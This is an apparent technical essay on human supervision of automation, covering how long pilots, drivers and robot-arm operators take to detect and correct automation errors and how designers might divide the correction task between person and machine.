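# Human response delays to automation errors and the choice of who corrects them

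## What a supervisor of automation has to do when it errs

In supervisory control, automation carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, plant operators supervise the controllers that hold temperatures and pressures steady, and, more recently, programmers supervise software agents that edit code. The automation sometimes errs, and the person notices late or not at all. The system's designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the person or the automation will correct errors, or whether one will do so when the other has failed to.

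Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 13 people supervise a remote robot arm that sorted three coloured objects into boxes of matching colour. The arm was supposed to take the red object first, then the green, then the yellow. The supervisor watched a monitor that showed the workspace from behind and from the side and listed the order of the objects. In some trials, the researchers made the arm go for the wrong object. A supervisor who noticed could switch to manual control and steer the arm with a hand-held controller, but only until the grasp was confirmed. After that, the wrong object went into the box of its own colour, and the remaining objects got a new order.

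The wrong grasp is an automation error, which is any action, omission or output of the automation that departs from what the task required, whether or not a component broke. The arm's motors, cameras and gripper may all be working properly when it lifts the wrong thing. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report on air traffic management for the European agency EUROCONTROL, point out that software does not wear out as mechanical parts do. It can meet its specification exactly and still lead to an accident.

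The correction task is the work of fixing an automation error, and it takes several forms. If the gripper closes without grasping anything, the supervisor can have the arm repeat the action. If the arm is still reaching for the wrong object, the supervisor can override it by naming another target, or take over and steer. If the arm has already lifted the wrong object, somebody has to undo the grasp.

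### Detecting, explaining and correcting

When automation errs, its supervisor has to detect the error, understand it and correct it. *Understanding human management of automation errors*, a systematic review by McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), calls this whole process error management. Other writers call the middle stage diagnosis or explanation, and some divide correction further. *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective*, for example, separates planning a recovery from executing it. The simpler division into detecting, explaining and correcting is enough to show where the supervisor spends time.

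Detection takes time partly because the evidence arrives late. The arm's software may select the green object well before the arm moves, and at first a reach for the green object looks much like a reach for the red one beside it. The supervisor also has to be looking at the screen and remember which colour comes next. In some systems the automation hides the evidence. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a tank leaks and the controller keeps opening the inlet to hold the level, the displayed level stays normal until the inlet can open no further.

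Explaining an error takes time because an odd reading has more than one possible cause. The supervisor of the robot arm may wonder whether the robot has mistaken the colour, the camera angle is misleading, or the order on the list has changed. How long this takes depends a good deal on what the supervisor knew before the error. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring when a sudden fault occurs has no time to prepare this way, and must either act on very little information or spend time gathering more.

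The correcting stage includes choosing a remedy, reaching the control and carrying out the remedy. The operator also needs time to shift from monitoring to controlling.

People don't always go through these stages in order. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, put 12 airline pilots through a one-hour simulator flight with three difficult automation-related events, and compared their actions with the path an ideal pilot would follow. The pilots seldom followed it. They often detected a disturbance late, and they rarely diagnosed it at all, because they lacked knowledge of the system or had no time. Many fell back on generic recovery strategies that the researchers judged inefficient. A pilot has to detect a disturbance to respond to it, but can skip explaining it. For example, a pilot who notices an unwanted climb can level the aircraft without knowing why it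 was climbing. Skipping the explanation shortens the delay but risks a clumsy or wrong correction.

In *A systems perspective of managing error recovery and tactical re-planning*, Kontogiannis complained that research on managing human error had dealt almost entirely with detecting errors and that little was known about recovering from them.

### One error on a timeline

The terms for measuring this can all be placed on one timeline. The figures below are invented for illustration. In the example, the arm should take the red object but reaches for the green one.

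| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The arm starts towards the green object |
| 2.5 | The supervisor notices that something is wrong |
| 3.5 | The supervisor works out that the arm has the wrong target |
| 4.0 | The supervisor presses the button for manual control |
| 5.5 | Last moment at which pressing the button still prevents the grasp |
| 6.0 | The gripper closes |

The response delay is the time from the start of an automation error to the person's first corrective action, so here it is 4.0 seconds. The first 2.5 seconds of it are the detection time, the part that passes before the person notices that something is wrong. The time available runs from the start of the error to the last moment at which a correction can still prevent the harm. That moment comes at 5.5 seconds and not at 6.0, because the arm in this example needs half a second to halt after the button goes down. With *R*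 for the response delay and *T* for the time available, the person corrects in time if

*R* ≤ *T*.

The supervisor in the table has 1.5 seconds to spare. If the same person had been reading a message for the first three seconds and everything else had taken as long as before, the response delay would have been 7.0 seconds. The gripper would have closed one second before the response.

That late response is still a response. A miss is an automation error to which the person does not respond within the period observed. If the experimenter stops the clock at 30 seconds, an error that the supervisor reacts to after 40 seconds counts as a miss. Misses have no response delay, so the average delay of the responses alone can be short even when a large share of the errors go uncorrected.

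The table describes a silent failure, an automation error that triggers no alert, so the person must notice it unaided. An alarm when the arm chose the wrong target would have cut the detection time, but it would need a device that can tell the wrong target from the right one. An alarm can also fail. Bainbridge asked who would notice that, and answered that operators will not monitor an alarm system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

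Both quantities vary with the design of the system. Shorrock and Straeter note that the speed and processing power that justify automation in air traffic control also leave less time to deal with its disturbances, and that denser traffic and greater technical complexity have the same effect.

### Correcting an error and repairing its result

Before the gripper closes, the supervisor can prevent the wrong grasp. Afterwards, the supervisor can only deal with the wrong object in the gripper, for example by putting it back or by making a new plan around it. Putting it back is what engineers sometimes call backward recovery, which restores an earlier state. Making a new plan is forward recovery, which continues to the goal from the state the error produced. The new order of objects in the sorting experiment was a forward recovery.

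Whether a supervisor can correct an error while it unfolds depends on the response delay, because the supervisor must act before the available time runs out. Repairing an error afterwards has no such fixed limit. A green block in the wrong box will be as easy to move in an hour as it is now. But if the arm has dropped a glass, responding quickly after the fall will not help.

Errors whose effects grow over time fall between these cases. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, *Beyond Automation Surprises* (2005), Nikolic and Sarter found that features of the cockpit's feedback made pilots slower to detect disturbances to the flight path, which made the disturbances more severe. With such errors, a longer delay leaves more to repair. If a designer can make errors easy to undo, or harmless for a while, the supervisor has less need to respond quickly.

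### Who corrects

Allocation is the decision whether a task belongs to the person, to the automation, or to each under stated conditions. For the correction task there are four main possibilities:

1. The person alone corrects. If the supervisor does nothing, the arm finishes the wrong grasp.
2. The person corrects first, with automatic backup. The supervisor chooses the remedy, and if none has come by a set moment the arm does something simple, such as stopping.
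3. The automation corrects, subject to the person's veto. The arm displays the correction that it is about to make and makes it unless the supervisor objects.
4. The automation alone corrects. The arm releases the wrong object and picks up the right one, and the supervisor may learn of it afterwards or not at all.

The two middle arrangements, automatic backup and veto, need a waiting period, a set time that the automation gives the person to act or object before it acts itself. With automatic backup, the person has to find the error and think of a remedy in that time. With a veto, the person only has to judge a remedy already on the screen, though judging it well may require just as much understanding of what went wrong.

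Every arrangement except the first requires the automation to detect its own error, which is often the hard part. The arm in the sorting experiment registered a grasp by whether its gripper was open or closed. A sensor that also measured how far the fingers had closed could reveal a grasp of empty air, but could not distinguish colours if the objects were the same size. If the arm picked the wrong object because its camera misread the colour, a second reading from the same camera may well repeat the mistake. Duplicating the equipment gives only limited protection, because a common cause can disable the original and the copy together.

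White, Bisland and colleagues (2020), who designed an interface for operating robots remotely, argued that a robot's self-correction need not be perfect as long as it fixes the most frequent errors. This is a premise of their design, not a measured result, and it does not specify who should deal with the less frequent errors.

The choice of who corrects errors is separate from the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the automation does, from gathering information through deciding to acting. Any of the four allocations of the correction task can be combined with any degree of automation that leaves a person watching. Lin and colleagues compared three degrees on the same sorting task. Under manual control, the person did everything; under shared control, the person moved the arm near an object and the robot did the precise grasping and placing; under supervisory control, the robot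 did everything. When the robot made no errors, the task took an average of 116, 83 and 44 seconds respectively. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a virtual-reality study with 16 participants, tested an intermediate division. The operator looked at a rock, the system highlighted it, and the arm moved only after the operator pressed a button. This cut the mean time per rock from about 48 seconds to 18, though manual control remained better for precise placement. The button also lets the operator reject a wrong target before the arm moves. However, more automation can also lengthen the response delay.

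### Bainbridge's argument

Three of the four allocations rely on the person to some extent, and Bainbridge's paper gives a reason to worry about that. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator now mostly watches, and takes over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, waits to see the result and overshoots the other way. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet taking over requires more skill than ordinary running does, because something is already wrong with the process.

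Having an unskilled monitor call an expert would not solve the problem, because the expert gets out of practice too. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also restates the point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for. Supervision is harder still when a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Nobody can then check each decision as the computer makes it, so the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable.

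Bainbridge's argument also applies to robots that correct some of their own errors. If a robot fixes the frequent ones, its supervisor handles only the infrequent ones and gets less practice. The sorting experiment does not test this, because errors made up at least one in six actions in every trial that had planted errors, and the participants had practised with the controls shortly before. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and her knowledge of process plants and reported no new measurements, so the size of the effect in any particular system still has to be measured.

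She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also argued that the choice between a human and an automatic response should depend on the time available. An operator who has several minutes to work out what is happening can shut the process down. If failure develops somewhat faster, thoroughly drilled responses may gain time, with the automation performing any actions the operator cannot fit in. If failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

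## How long people take to notice and correct an error

Bainbridge's advice to let the time available decide between a human and an automatic response helps only if the designer knows how long the human will take. The designer cannot time the supervisors of a system that does not exist yet, and so has to use times measured on people doing similar work, usually in a simulator. Pilots in the studies below took from a fraction of a second to more than four minutes, with the longest time for an instrument that had gradually gone wrong. Much of that range comes from differences between the failures, but some comes from what the experimenters chose to time.

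### Where the clock starts and stops

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, made the autopilot of a simulated light aircraft fail in several ways while private and professional pilots were flying it. In one failure, the motor that moves the ailerons ran to its stop and rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second. The 24 pilots took their first corrective action, which marks the end of the response delay, after 3.17 seconds on average. They took 7.29 seconds on average to disconnect the autopilot, and in most cases they turned the yoke against the roll before or while doing so. A designer who needs the autopilot switched off has to use the 7.29-second figure.

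The gap between a person's first response and the correction can be much wider. An aircraft's pitch trim holds the nose at a chosen angle so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. When Beringer and Harris made the trim motor run away and drive the nose down, pilots took their first action after 12.2 seconds on average. They took 36.4 seconds to pull a circuit breaker, which was the only way to fix the fault.

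Choosing when to start timing can be just as awkward. When an autopilot goes dead, it stops responding to its inputs, and the aircraft flies on much as before. The pilot has nothing to notice until a gust or the flight path calls for a correction. Response times measured from the failure therefore include some seconds in which nobody could have responded. This does no harm as long as the designer also measures the time available from the failure.

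Some official figures for response delay leave out the time people take to detect the error. Under the US certification guidance for light aircraft that Beringer and Harris examined, a failing autopilot must not put the aircraft into a dangerous attitude within three seconds of the pilot detecting the failure. Test practice allowed one more second for detecting an obvious failure. Beringer and Harris quote a 1983 law journal article whose authors knew of no study that supported the three-second figure.

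### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a supervisor faces ten errors, misses one, and responds to the others after 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 24 seconds (invented numbers). The nine delays average 6.7 seconds. If the supervisor has 7 seconds to respond to each error, three of the ten are not corrected in time, even though the average delay is within the limit.

A designer needs to know *F*(*t*), the share of all errors, including missed ones, that people have begun to correct by time *t*. If *T* is the time available, the share that people respond to in time is *F*(*T*), which is 7/10 in the example. If people miss some errors altogether, *F* never reaches 1.

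Real delays have the same lopsided shape. In the first of their two studies, Beringer and Harris had the autopilot roll the aircraft past its intended bank at 6 degrees a second. The 29 pilots took between 1.8 and 107.1 seconds to disconnect it, with an average of 16.5 seconds and a median of only 8.5. Eighteen pilots disconnected it without doing anything else first, after 5.9 seconds on average. Ten others overpowered the autopilot by hand or steered through it while they watched what it did, and disconnected it after 26.3 seconds on average. The overall average is therefore not typical of either group. The 26.3 seconds also overstates the second group's response delay, because overpowering the autopilot is already a corrective action.

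Beringer and Harris wrote that a nine-second limit would accommodate 90 per cent of their pilots in this failure, but that is true only of the eighteen who disconnected the autopilot at once. Half of the full sample took longer than 8.5 seconds, so a designer who adopted the limit and expected the autopilot to be off by then would be wrong in a large share of cases.

### Pilots watching an autopilot

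*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures in automated systems, found the work sparse and partly contradictory. Some of its clearest figures on misses come from a simulator experiment reported in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968). Eighteen pilots, most of them from airlines, each flew 39 landing approaches in a simulated Boeing 707-720B with frosted windows. Below 450 feet, the experimenters made the autopilot fail in one of two main ways. It either stopped working in pitch or roll, or moved the controls slightly, so the aircraft drifted by about a quarter of a degree per second in pitch or a little more in roll. The experimenter in the first officer's seat scored a miss if the pilot had not noticed the failure within 30 seconds.

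The dead autopilot was much harder to notice. According to Gawron, pilots without a caution light took 15.68 seconds on average to detect it, compared with 7.15 seconds for the slow drift. They missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots and 5 of 216 drifts. At the speed and glide angle of the simulated approach, an aircraft sinks roughly 170 feet in 15.68 seconds, a good part of the height at which these failures began.

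Pilots missed 39 of 216 silent failures, or 18 per cent, but that figure pools three levels of help. Pilots had only the ordinary warning flags on the instruments, or a caution light as well, or a caution light and a panel that named the fault. The 216 failures came from 18 pilots, three levels of help, two axes and two trials, so only 72 occurred without a caution light. Gawron reports that the light reduced the number of misses. The miss rate without it must therefore have been above 18 per cent, and could have been as high as 54 per cent if all 39 misses fell among those 72 failures. The pilots were also on the alert, since Vreuls and colleagues note that they must have realised very early that something would fail on every approach.

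Beringer and Harris came closer to ordinary flying by telling their pilots that the study concerned the routine use of autopilots and leaving 13 to 15 minutes between failures. Pilots disconnected the autopilot sooner when the aircraft moved faster. The median time was 3.1 seconds for a roll of 12 to 15 degrees per second, 8.5 seconds for a roll of 6 degrees per second, and 15.4 seconds when the nose sank at 0.2 degrees per second. Three pilots in the first study never diagnosed a slow pitch failure of this kind and flew by hand with the autopilot still engaged. Beringer and Harris excluded them from the averages. These pilots count as misses if response time is measured to disconnection, but they may have responded quite quickly if it is measured to the first useful movement of the yoke.

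The slowest times came from a failed instrument. The attitude indicator, which shows a pilot the aircraft's pitch and bank, drifted until it displayed a false bank to the right, and the autopilot followed it into a real bank to the left. Half of the pilots needed more than 34.8 seconds to recognise the general problem, and one needed 263 seconds. They had control of the aircraft well before that, first levelling the wings after about 22 seconds on average, with the help of a faint horizon between two layers of cloud.

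A quick first action did not guarantee a recovery. When the trim ran away nose-down, the autopilot at first held the nose up and so hid the fault, much as the controller in Bainbridge's tank example hides a leak. Three-quarters of the pilots had taken some action within ten seconds, but 13 of the 24 flights still ended with the aircraft over its speed limit or about to hit the ground. At least some of those 13 pilots had therefore acted within ten seconds. The median pilot pulled the circuit breaker after 16.1 seconds, and in one typical failed recovery the approach ended about 18 seconds after the trim began to run.

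The full report is a better source for these numbers than Gawron, who cites an earlier conference paper by Beringer from 1996. Gawron gives 21.2 to 85.1 seconds as the range for the slow pitch failure, but in the full report those figures are the longest times of two separate groups of pilots for the slow roll failure.

### Drivers and steering that drifts

The failures in the pilot experiments differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how the delay depends on the time available to correct a failure. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied that time directly. Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds sat in a driving simulator while the car steered itself round a bend at about 18 miles an hour. At some point in each trial, the simulator added a constant error to the steering without any alert,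 and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. If the driver did nothing, a large error would take the car to the edge in 2.2 seconds, and the smallest would take it there in 19.5 seconds. The driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

Let *B* be the time the car would have taken to reach the edge, counted from the start of the failure, and *M* the part of it still left when the driver took over, both in seconds. The line that Mole and colleagues fitted to the trials without any extra task was

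*M* = 0.33 + 0.36 *B*.

The response delay *R* is the part that the driver used up, so

*R* = *B* − *M* = 0.64 *B* − 0.33.

This gives a delay of about 1.1 seconds for the most severe failure and about 5.8 seconds for one that left 9.55 seconds. For each additional second available, drivers responded almost two-thirds of a second later. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the error they see over time, so a small error has to last longer before they act on it. Whatever the mechanism, a designer cannot apply the delay measured on a gentle failure to a severe one, or assume that all the extra time from a gentler failure will add to the safety margin.

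The delays varied considerably around this line, especially for gentle failures. About 61 per cent of the variation came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35 per cent came from differences between drivers. Choosing only quick drivers would therefore leave most of the variation in place, although the percentages are approximate because there were so few participants.

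In half of the trials, the drivers also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and kept count. This mental load cut the average margin by only about a tenth of a second. It also probably made the delays somewhat more variable, and it made the first turn of the wheel about 12 per cent smaller at the same distance from danger.

The drivers left the road only nine times. To estimate how often a wider population would do so, Mole and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate many drivers and counted a lane departure whenever less than half a second remained at take-over. When the failure left two seconds, the simulated drivers departed from the lane in 1.3 per cent of cases without the listening task and 4.4 per cent with it. A shift of a tenth of a second in the average and a slightly wider spread thus more than tripled lane departures,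 an increase that would barely be visible from the average alone.

Mole and colleagues call these percentages a best case. Their drivers met a steering error in every trial, had no traffic to deal with and had little else to look at. But the simulator did not move, and in a real car, feeling the car drift might help a driver notice the error sooner.

### Delays after an alert

Most research on drivers taking over from automation concerns a different event, in which the car recognises that it is reaching a limit and asks the driver to take control. Zhang and colleagues pooled studies of such requests in a 2019 meta-analysis. According to Mole and colleagues, it found that drivers busy with a purely auditory task took over about as quickly as drivers doing nothing else. That contradicts the Leeds result, though perhaps not by much. The meta-analysis combined many set-ups, including some in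 which the driver could brake as well as steer, and this variation could easily hide a difference of one or two tenths of a second.

It also estimates that drivers who had not met a take-over request before were about one second slower than drivers who had. When Mole and colleagues added that second to their simulation of a car that stops turning on a typical British rural bend or motorway curve, more than three-quarters of the failures ended with the car outside the lane. The estimate comes from drivers who received a request, so using it here relies on the guess that surprise adds about as much delay when nothing announces the failure. Even with that caveat, the result shows that the low percentages from a practised group are weak evidence about an unprepared one.

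Delays measured after an alert can't be used to estimate delays after a silent failure, because a person who is alerted only has to react to a sound or a light, not notice the error unaided. These delays are also usually measured from the alert, though the error may have started earlier. In the experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, the warning system needed five seconds of accumulated error before it lit the caution light for an autopilot failure. A pilot who reacted two seconds after the light would have responded seven seconds after the error began. A car that detects its own limits can also alert the driver with time to spare, whereas a silent failure may begin when the car is already going off course.

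Mole and colleagues mention earlier laboratory studies in which drivers responded within one or two seconds when the automation failed without an alert and the need to steer was urgent and obvious.

An alert does not guarantee a quick response either. Two pilots in Beringer and Harris's first study never heard the warning tone for the trim failure, possibly because they had lost some of their high-frequency hearing. In the second study, half of the pilots got a tone with the nose-down trim failure and half got only a warning light. Seven of the thirteen lost flights had the tone and six did not, and Beringer and Harris found no detectable difference in the time to the first response. There were too few flights to prove the tone useless, but a designer would be unwise to assume that an untested alarm saves time.

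### Faults that take an hour

The best figures at hand suggest that explaining the fault does not take up most of the time when supervisors have minutes or hours to respond instead of seconds. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used logs from a control centre for China's satellite navigation system to analyse 180 failures of one type of on-board instrument over 16 months. In each case an alarm went off, and the operators judged whether the fault lay in the satellite's equipment. They then asked a second centre to diagnose and repair the equipment, and restarted the navigation service once it was working again.

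The initial judgement took 3.02 minutes on average, the diagnosis and repair at the second centre 22.59 minutes, and the restart 52.71 minutes. Even if the second centre had spent all of its time on diagnosis, the diagnosis would have taken less than half as long as the restart. If the request to the second centre counts as the first corrective action, the response delay was about three minutes and the rest of the correction took about 75, so a quicker first judgement could save at most about three of the 78 minutes.

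These averages also have wide spreads, with standard deviations of 2.55, 18.66 and 29.97 minutes. Because no judgement can take less than zero minutes, a standard deviation of 2.55 around an average of 3.02 suggests a long tail of slow judgements. The operators recorded the times themselves, to the nearest minute, which makes the shortest stage the least reliable. Timing also started when they logged the alarm, so the logs don't show how long an alarm rang before someone attended to it. Since all 180 failures were eventually resolved, the logs can't be used to estimate how often operators miss a fault.

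The airline pilots whom Nikolic and Sarter observed had far less time, and they rarely diagnosed a disturbance. They still completed their flight in a simulated Boeing 747-400 successfully on the whole, often by using highly automated flight modes to deal with the consequences of an error. An average diagnosis time would measure something that most of these pilots rarely did, so the useful measure for work of this kind is the time until the aircraft is back under control, as it was with the failed attitude indicator.

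### The measurements side by side

Two rows below come from the line that Mole and colleagues fitted, and the spreads in those rows are approximate. Delays are in seconds except for the satellite faults.

| Setting | Failure | Clock stops at | Delay | Spread | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on approach (Vreuls and colleagues) | Autopilot dead, no caution light | Detection | Mean 15.68 | Not given in Gawron's review | 39 of 216, with and without light |
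| Same | Slow drift, no caution light | Detection | Mean 7.15 | Not given in Gawron's review | 5 of 216, with and without light |
| Light aircraft (Beringer and Harris), first study | Roll at 6°/s | Disconnection | Median 8.5, mean 16.5 | 1.8 to 107.1 | None reported |
| Light aircraft, second study | Roll at 12–15°/s | First response | Median 3.1, mean 3.2 | 1.1 to 4.9 | None reported |
| Same | Nose sinking at 0.2°/s | First response | Median 12.5, mean 16.6 | 0.3 to 73.7 | None reported |
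| Same | Attitude indicator drifts | First diagnosis | Median 34.8, mean 48.8 | 12.7 to 263 | None reported |
| Same | Trim runs nose-down, with warning light | First action | Median 6.1, mean 12.2 | 90% within 15 | None reported, but 13 of 24 flights lost |
| Car on a bend (Mole and colleagues) | Steering error, edge 2.2 s away | Take-over | Mean about 1.1 | Standard deviation about 0.3 | In 14% of all trials, no take-over before the trial ended |
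| Same | Steering error, edge 9.55 s away | Take-over | Mean about 5.8 | Standard deviation about 1.1 | As above |
| Satellite control (Wu and colleagues) | Instrument fault, with alarm | Initial judgement | Mean 3.02 min | Standard deviation 2.55 min | Unknown, only resolved faults |

The two airliner rows can be compared with each other, as can the two car rows, because only the failure differed within each pair. Among the light-aircraft rows, the fast roll, the sinking nose and the runaway trim can be compared because all three times end at the pilot's first response, though a warning light helped with the trim. The time for the roll at 6 degrees a second can be compared with the disconnection times given earlier, which were 3.1 seconds for the faster roll and 15.4 seconds for the sinking nose. The attitude indicator's time ends at diagnosis, which no other row measures.

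Comparisons between experiments are much weaker. The drivers took 1.1 seconds and the airline pilots 15.68, but this does not show that drivers are fourteen times quicker, because the car was visibly leaving the road while the aircraft with the failed autopilot at first did nothing unusual. The light-aircraft pilots thought they were testing the routine use of an autopilot, while the drivers and the airline pilots knew that something would soon go wrong. The satellite row is not comparable with any silent failure, because timing started only after an alarm had signalled the fault.

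## What makes the delay longer or shorter

Some of the variation in response delays comes from the failures themselves. Pilots, for example, notice a fast roll sooner than a slow one. The rest comes from the supervisor's situation, which the designer can partly control: whether the person is steering or only watching, what else they have to do, how often the automation errs, and how much of the task it does. Good experiments have given opposite results for several of these causes.

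### Watching and steering

A person steering a machine by hand has a good chance of noticing when it starts to behave oddly, because their movements stop having the usual effect. But steering also takes attention, which leaves less for noticing anything else. Experiments from the 1960s and 1970s supported both views.

In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) gave five student pilots a task in which a cursor had to follow a moving target on a small screen. The student moved the cursor with a control stick in half of the trials and watched an autopilot move it in the other half. The researchers adjusted the autopilot for each student so that its tracking errors were about as large as the student's own.

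The failure was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to the stick. Let *u* be the position of the stick and *v* the velocity of the cursor along one axis. Leaving out a random disturbance that the researchers added,

*v*(*t*) = (1 − *a*) *u*(*t*) + *a* ∫ *u* d*t*.

Normally *a* was 0.3, and the cursor's speed mostly followed the stick. When a failure began, *a* jumped to 0.9. Holding the stick to one side then made the cursor go faster and faster, so a student who steered as before would overshoot the target. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't pull it within six seconds, the system returned to normal and the failure counted as a miss.

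All five students responded sooner when they were steering, but they caught fewer of the failures. When they had no other task, they detected on average 48 per cent of the failures while steering and 69 per cent while watching, with only slightly more false alarms while watching. Wickens and Kessel still judged steering to be better overall, because responses were much faster and, on a measure that accounts for false alarms, only a little less accurate. A designer whose system leaves exactly six seconds to catch a failure could reasonably disagree, since the students caught more of the failures within that time when they were watching.

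Each student in this experiment had practised both roles, so the watchers could use what they had learned from steering. In a follow-up reported in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore split 18 students into three groups. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and the third only watched. This time the students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who watched, and their advantage on a combined score was roughly five times as large as before.

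Practice at steering also made the students better at watching later. Three days of watching did not help the group that kept watching, and it helped the group that switched to steering only slightly and briefly. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, likewise reported that the skill carried over from controlling to monitoring but not the other way. These results support Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should regularly run the process by hand, at least for detecting failures that change how the process responds to the controls.

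It is less certain why steering helped. Wickens and Kessel thought that people who steer notice changes in their own hand movements as they adapt to the failure, as well as what they see on the screen. According to Gawron, they later tested this by removing the stick's resistance, and detection got no worse. So the pressure of the stick against the hand was probably not the important cue, although the students could still sense where their hand was.

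A study of pilots in a landing simulator found the opposite. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots made simulated approaches with no visibility, in different winds, while flying the aircraft fully by hand, in one axis only, or not at all. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that the pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis than when they were flying it themselves. The pilots' workload was lowest when they only monitored. Gawron adds that every failure they missed was in an axis they were flying by hand.

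The kind of failure may explain much of the disagreement. In Ephrath's work, as Wickens and Kessel describe it, the failure pushed the aircraft off its path but did not change how it handled. The autopilot did not adapt to the failure, so a pilot who was watching could still see the deviation. A pilot flying by hand would tend to correct the deviation along with the effects of the wind, and so hide the fault, as the controller does in Bainbridge's tank example. Wickens and Kessel mention anecdotal reports of people who adapted so well to a change in a system's dynamics that they never noticed it.

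In such a case the response delay can be close to zero even though the person never detects the fault, because they are already correcting its effect. This may be harmless until they let go of the controls or the fault grows.

In 1981, Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting findings, and Gawron quotes it and finds it plausible. Controlling the system helps a person detect failures if it provides cues to the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, it only takes attention away from looking for failures. On this view, following a target with a cursor is simple and provides many useful cues, whereas landing an aircraft without visibility is demanding.

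Rouse offered this as a conjecture after seeing the results, and one half of it has more support than the other. Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload and of who was flying, and found that who was flying mattered most. When Wickens and Kessel added a second tracking task to their experiment, detection became slower and less accurate for both steering and watching, but the same one of the two remained better. The cues therefore seem to matter more than the workload, and a designer can consider them separately for each failure. If the failure makes the controls behave differently, a person who is steering will probably notice it sooner. If it looks like an ordinary disturbance, the person may correct for it without recognizing the failure.

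### Complacency when there is other work to do

Supervisors usually have other tasks besides watching the automation. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues (1996), which Gawron summarises, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while looking after an engine display. They detected 70 per cent of the engine malfunctions when they also did the engine task by hand, but less than 40 per cent when automation did it and they only had to catch what it missed. Pilots did better, but still detected less than 60 per cent. In another of these experiments, people detected a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

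People check automation less often when they have found it to be right nearly every time, which researchers call complacency. They give more attention to their other tasks, which will certainly go wrong if nobody does them. This shift is sensible up to a point, despite the suggestion of laziness in the word "complacency". It becomes a problem when people check too rarely given the harm a missed error could cause.

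A simple model shows how this affects both delays and misses. Suppose that a supervisor glances at a display once every *n* seconds, that an error stays visible for *d* seconds, and that any glance during that time reveals it. If errors are equally likely to start at any moment between two glances, the share that the supervisor catches is

*d* / *n*, or 1 if *d* is larger than *n*.

In an invented example, each error stays visible for 15 seconds. A supervisor who glances every 10 seconds catches every error, after 5 seconds on average. After months without an error, the same supervisor glances every 40 seconds and catches only 15/40 of errors, or 37.5 per cent, after 7.5 seconds on average. The average delay for caught errors has grown by only 2.5 seconds, although the supervisor now misses 62.5 per cent of errors.

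Real supervisors probably do worse than this, because a late glance may not reveal the error. A change on a screen attracts the eye while it is happening, but afterwards the supervisor has to remember what the reading should have been. Rensink's work on change blindness, the failure to notice visible changes, suggests that people who have not noticed a visual change within 5 to 10 seconds will probably miss it.

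The kind of extra work also matters. Gawron reports a 1980 experiment in which Wickens and Kessel gave people either mental arithmetic or a second tracking task. Arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while watching, and the second tracking task made them worse at it while steering. Wickens and Kessel concluded that watching depends on perception and thought, which arithmetic also uses, while steering depends more on the processes that control movement. If that is right, a supervisor who only watches should not have to read messages or do paperwork at the same time, even though neither requires much movement.

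False alarms add work too. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), also in Gawron's review, had 39 maritime students diagnose disturbances on a simulated ship, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms made the students check the automated systems more often, the opposite of complacency. But the students also took longer to solve the problems, partly because they dealt with one disturbance at a time while the others waited. More frequent checking can therefore shorten detection time and still lengthen the whole correction.

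### The first failure

People tend to respond most slowly to the first failure they meet. They do not expect one, so they rarely look for it. If they do see something odd, they may take it for a display quirk or an intended manoeuvre, because they have never seen a failure. Once they decide that something is wrong, they still have to work out what to do, perhaps with controls they have not touched for months. After experiencing one failure, they know to look for another, can recognise it and remember what worked.

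Zhang and colleagues estimated that drivers take an extra second to respond to their first take-over request. The added delay is probably longer when automation fails silently, because people who don't expect a failure check the automation less often. This can add far more than a second to their response or make them miss the failure entirely.

Most experiments provide little data on first failures, because each participant can have only one. In an invented example, participants each experience ten failures and take 20 seconds to respond to the first and 5 seconds to each of the others, for an average of 6.5 seconds. If the finished system errs about once a year, its supervisors will respond to nearly every failure as if it were their first, so the 20-second figure is the relevant one. Testing more failures per person would make the average even more misleading by bringing it closer to 5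 seconds.

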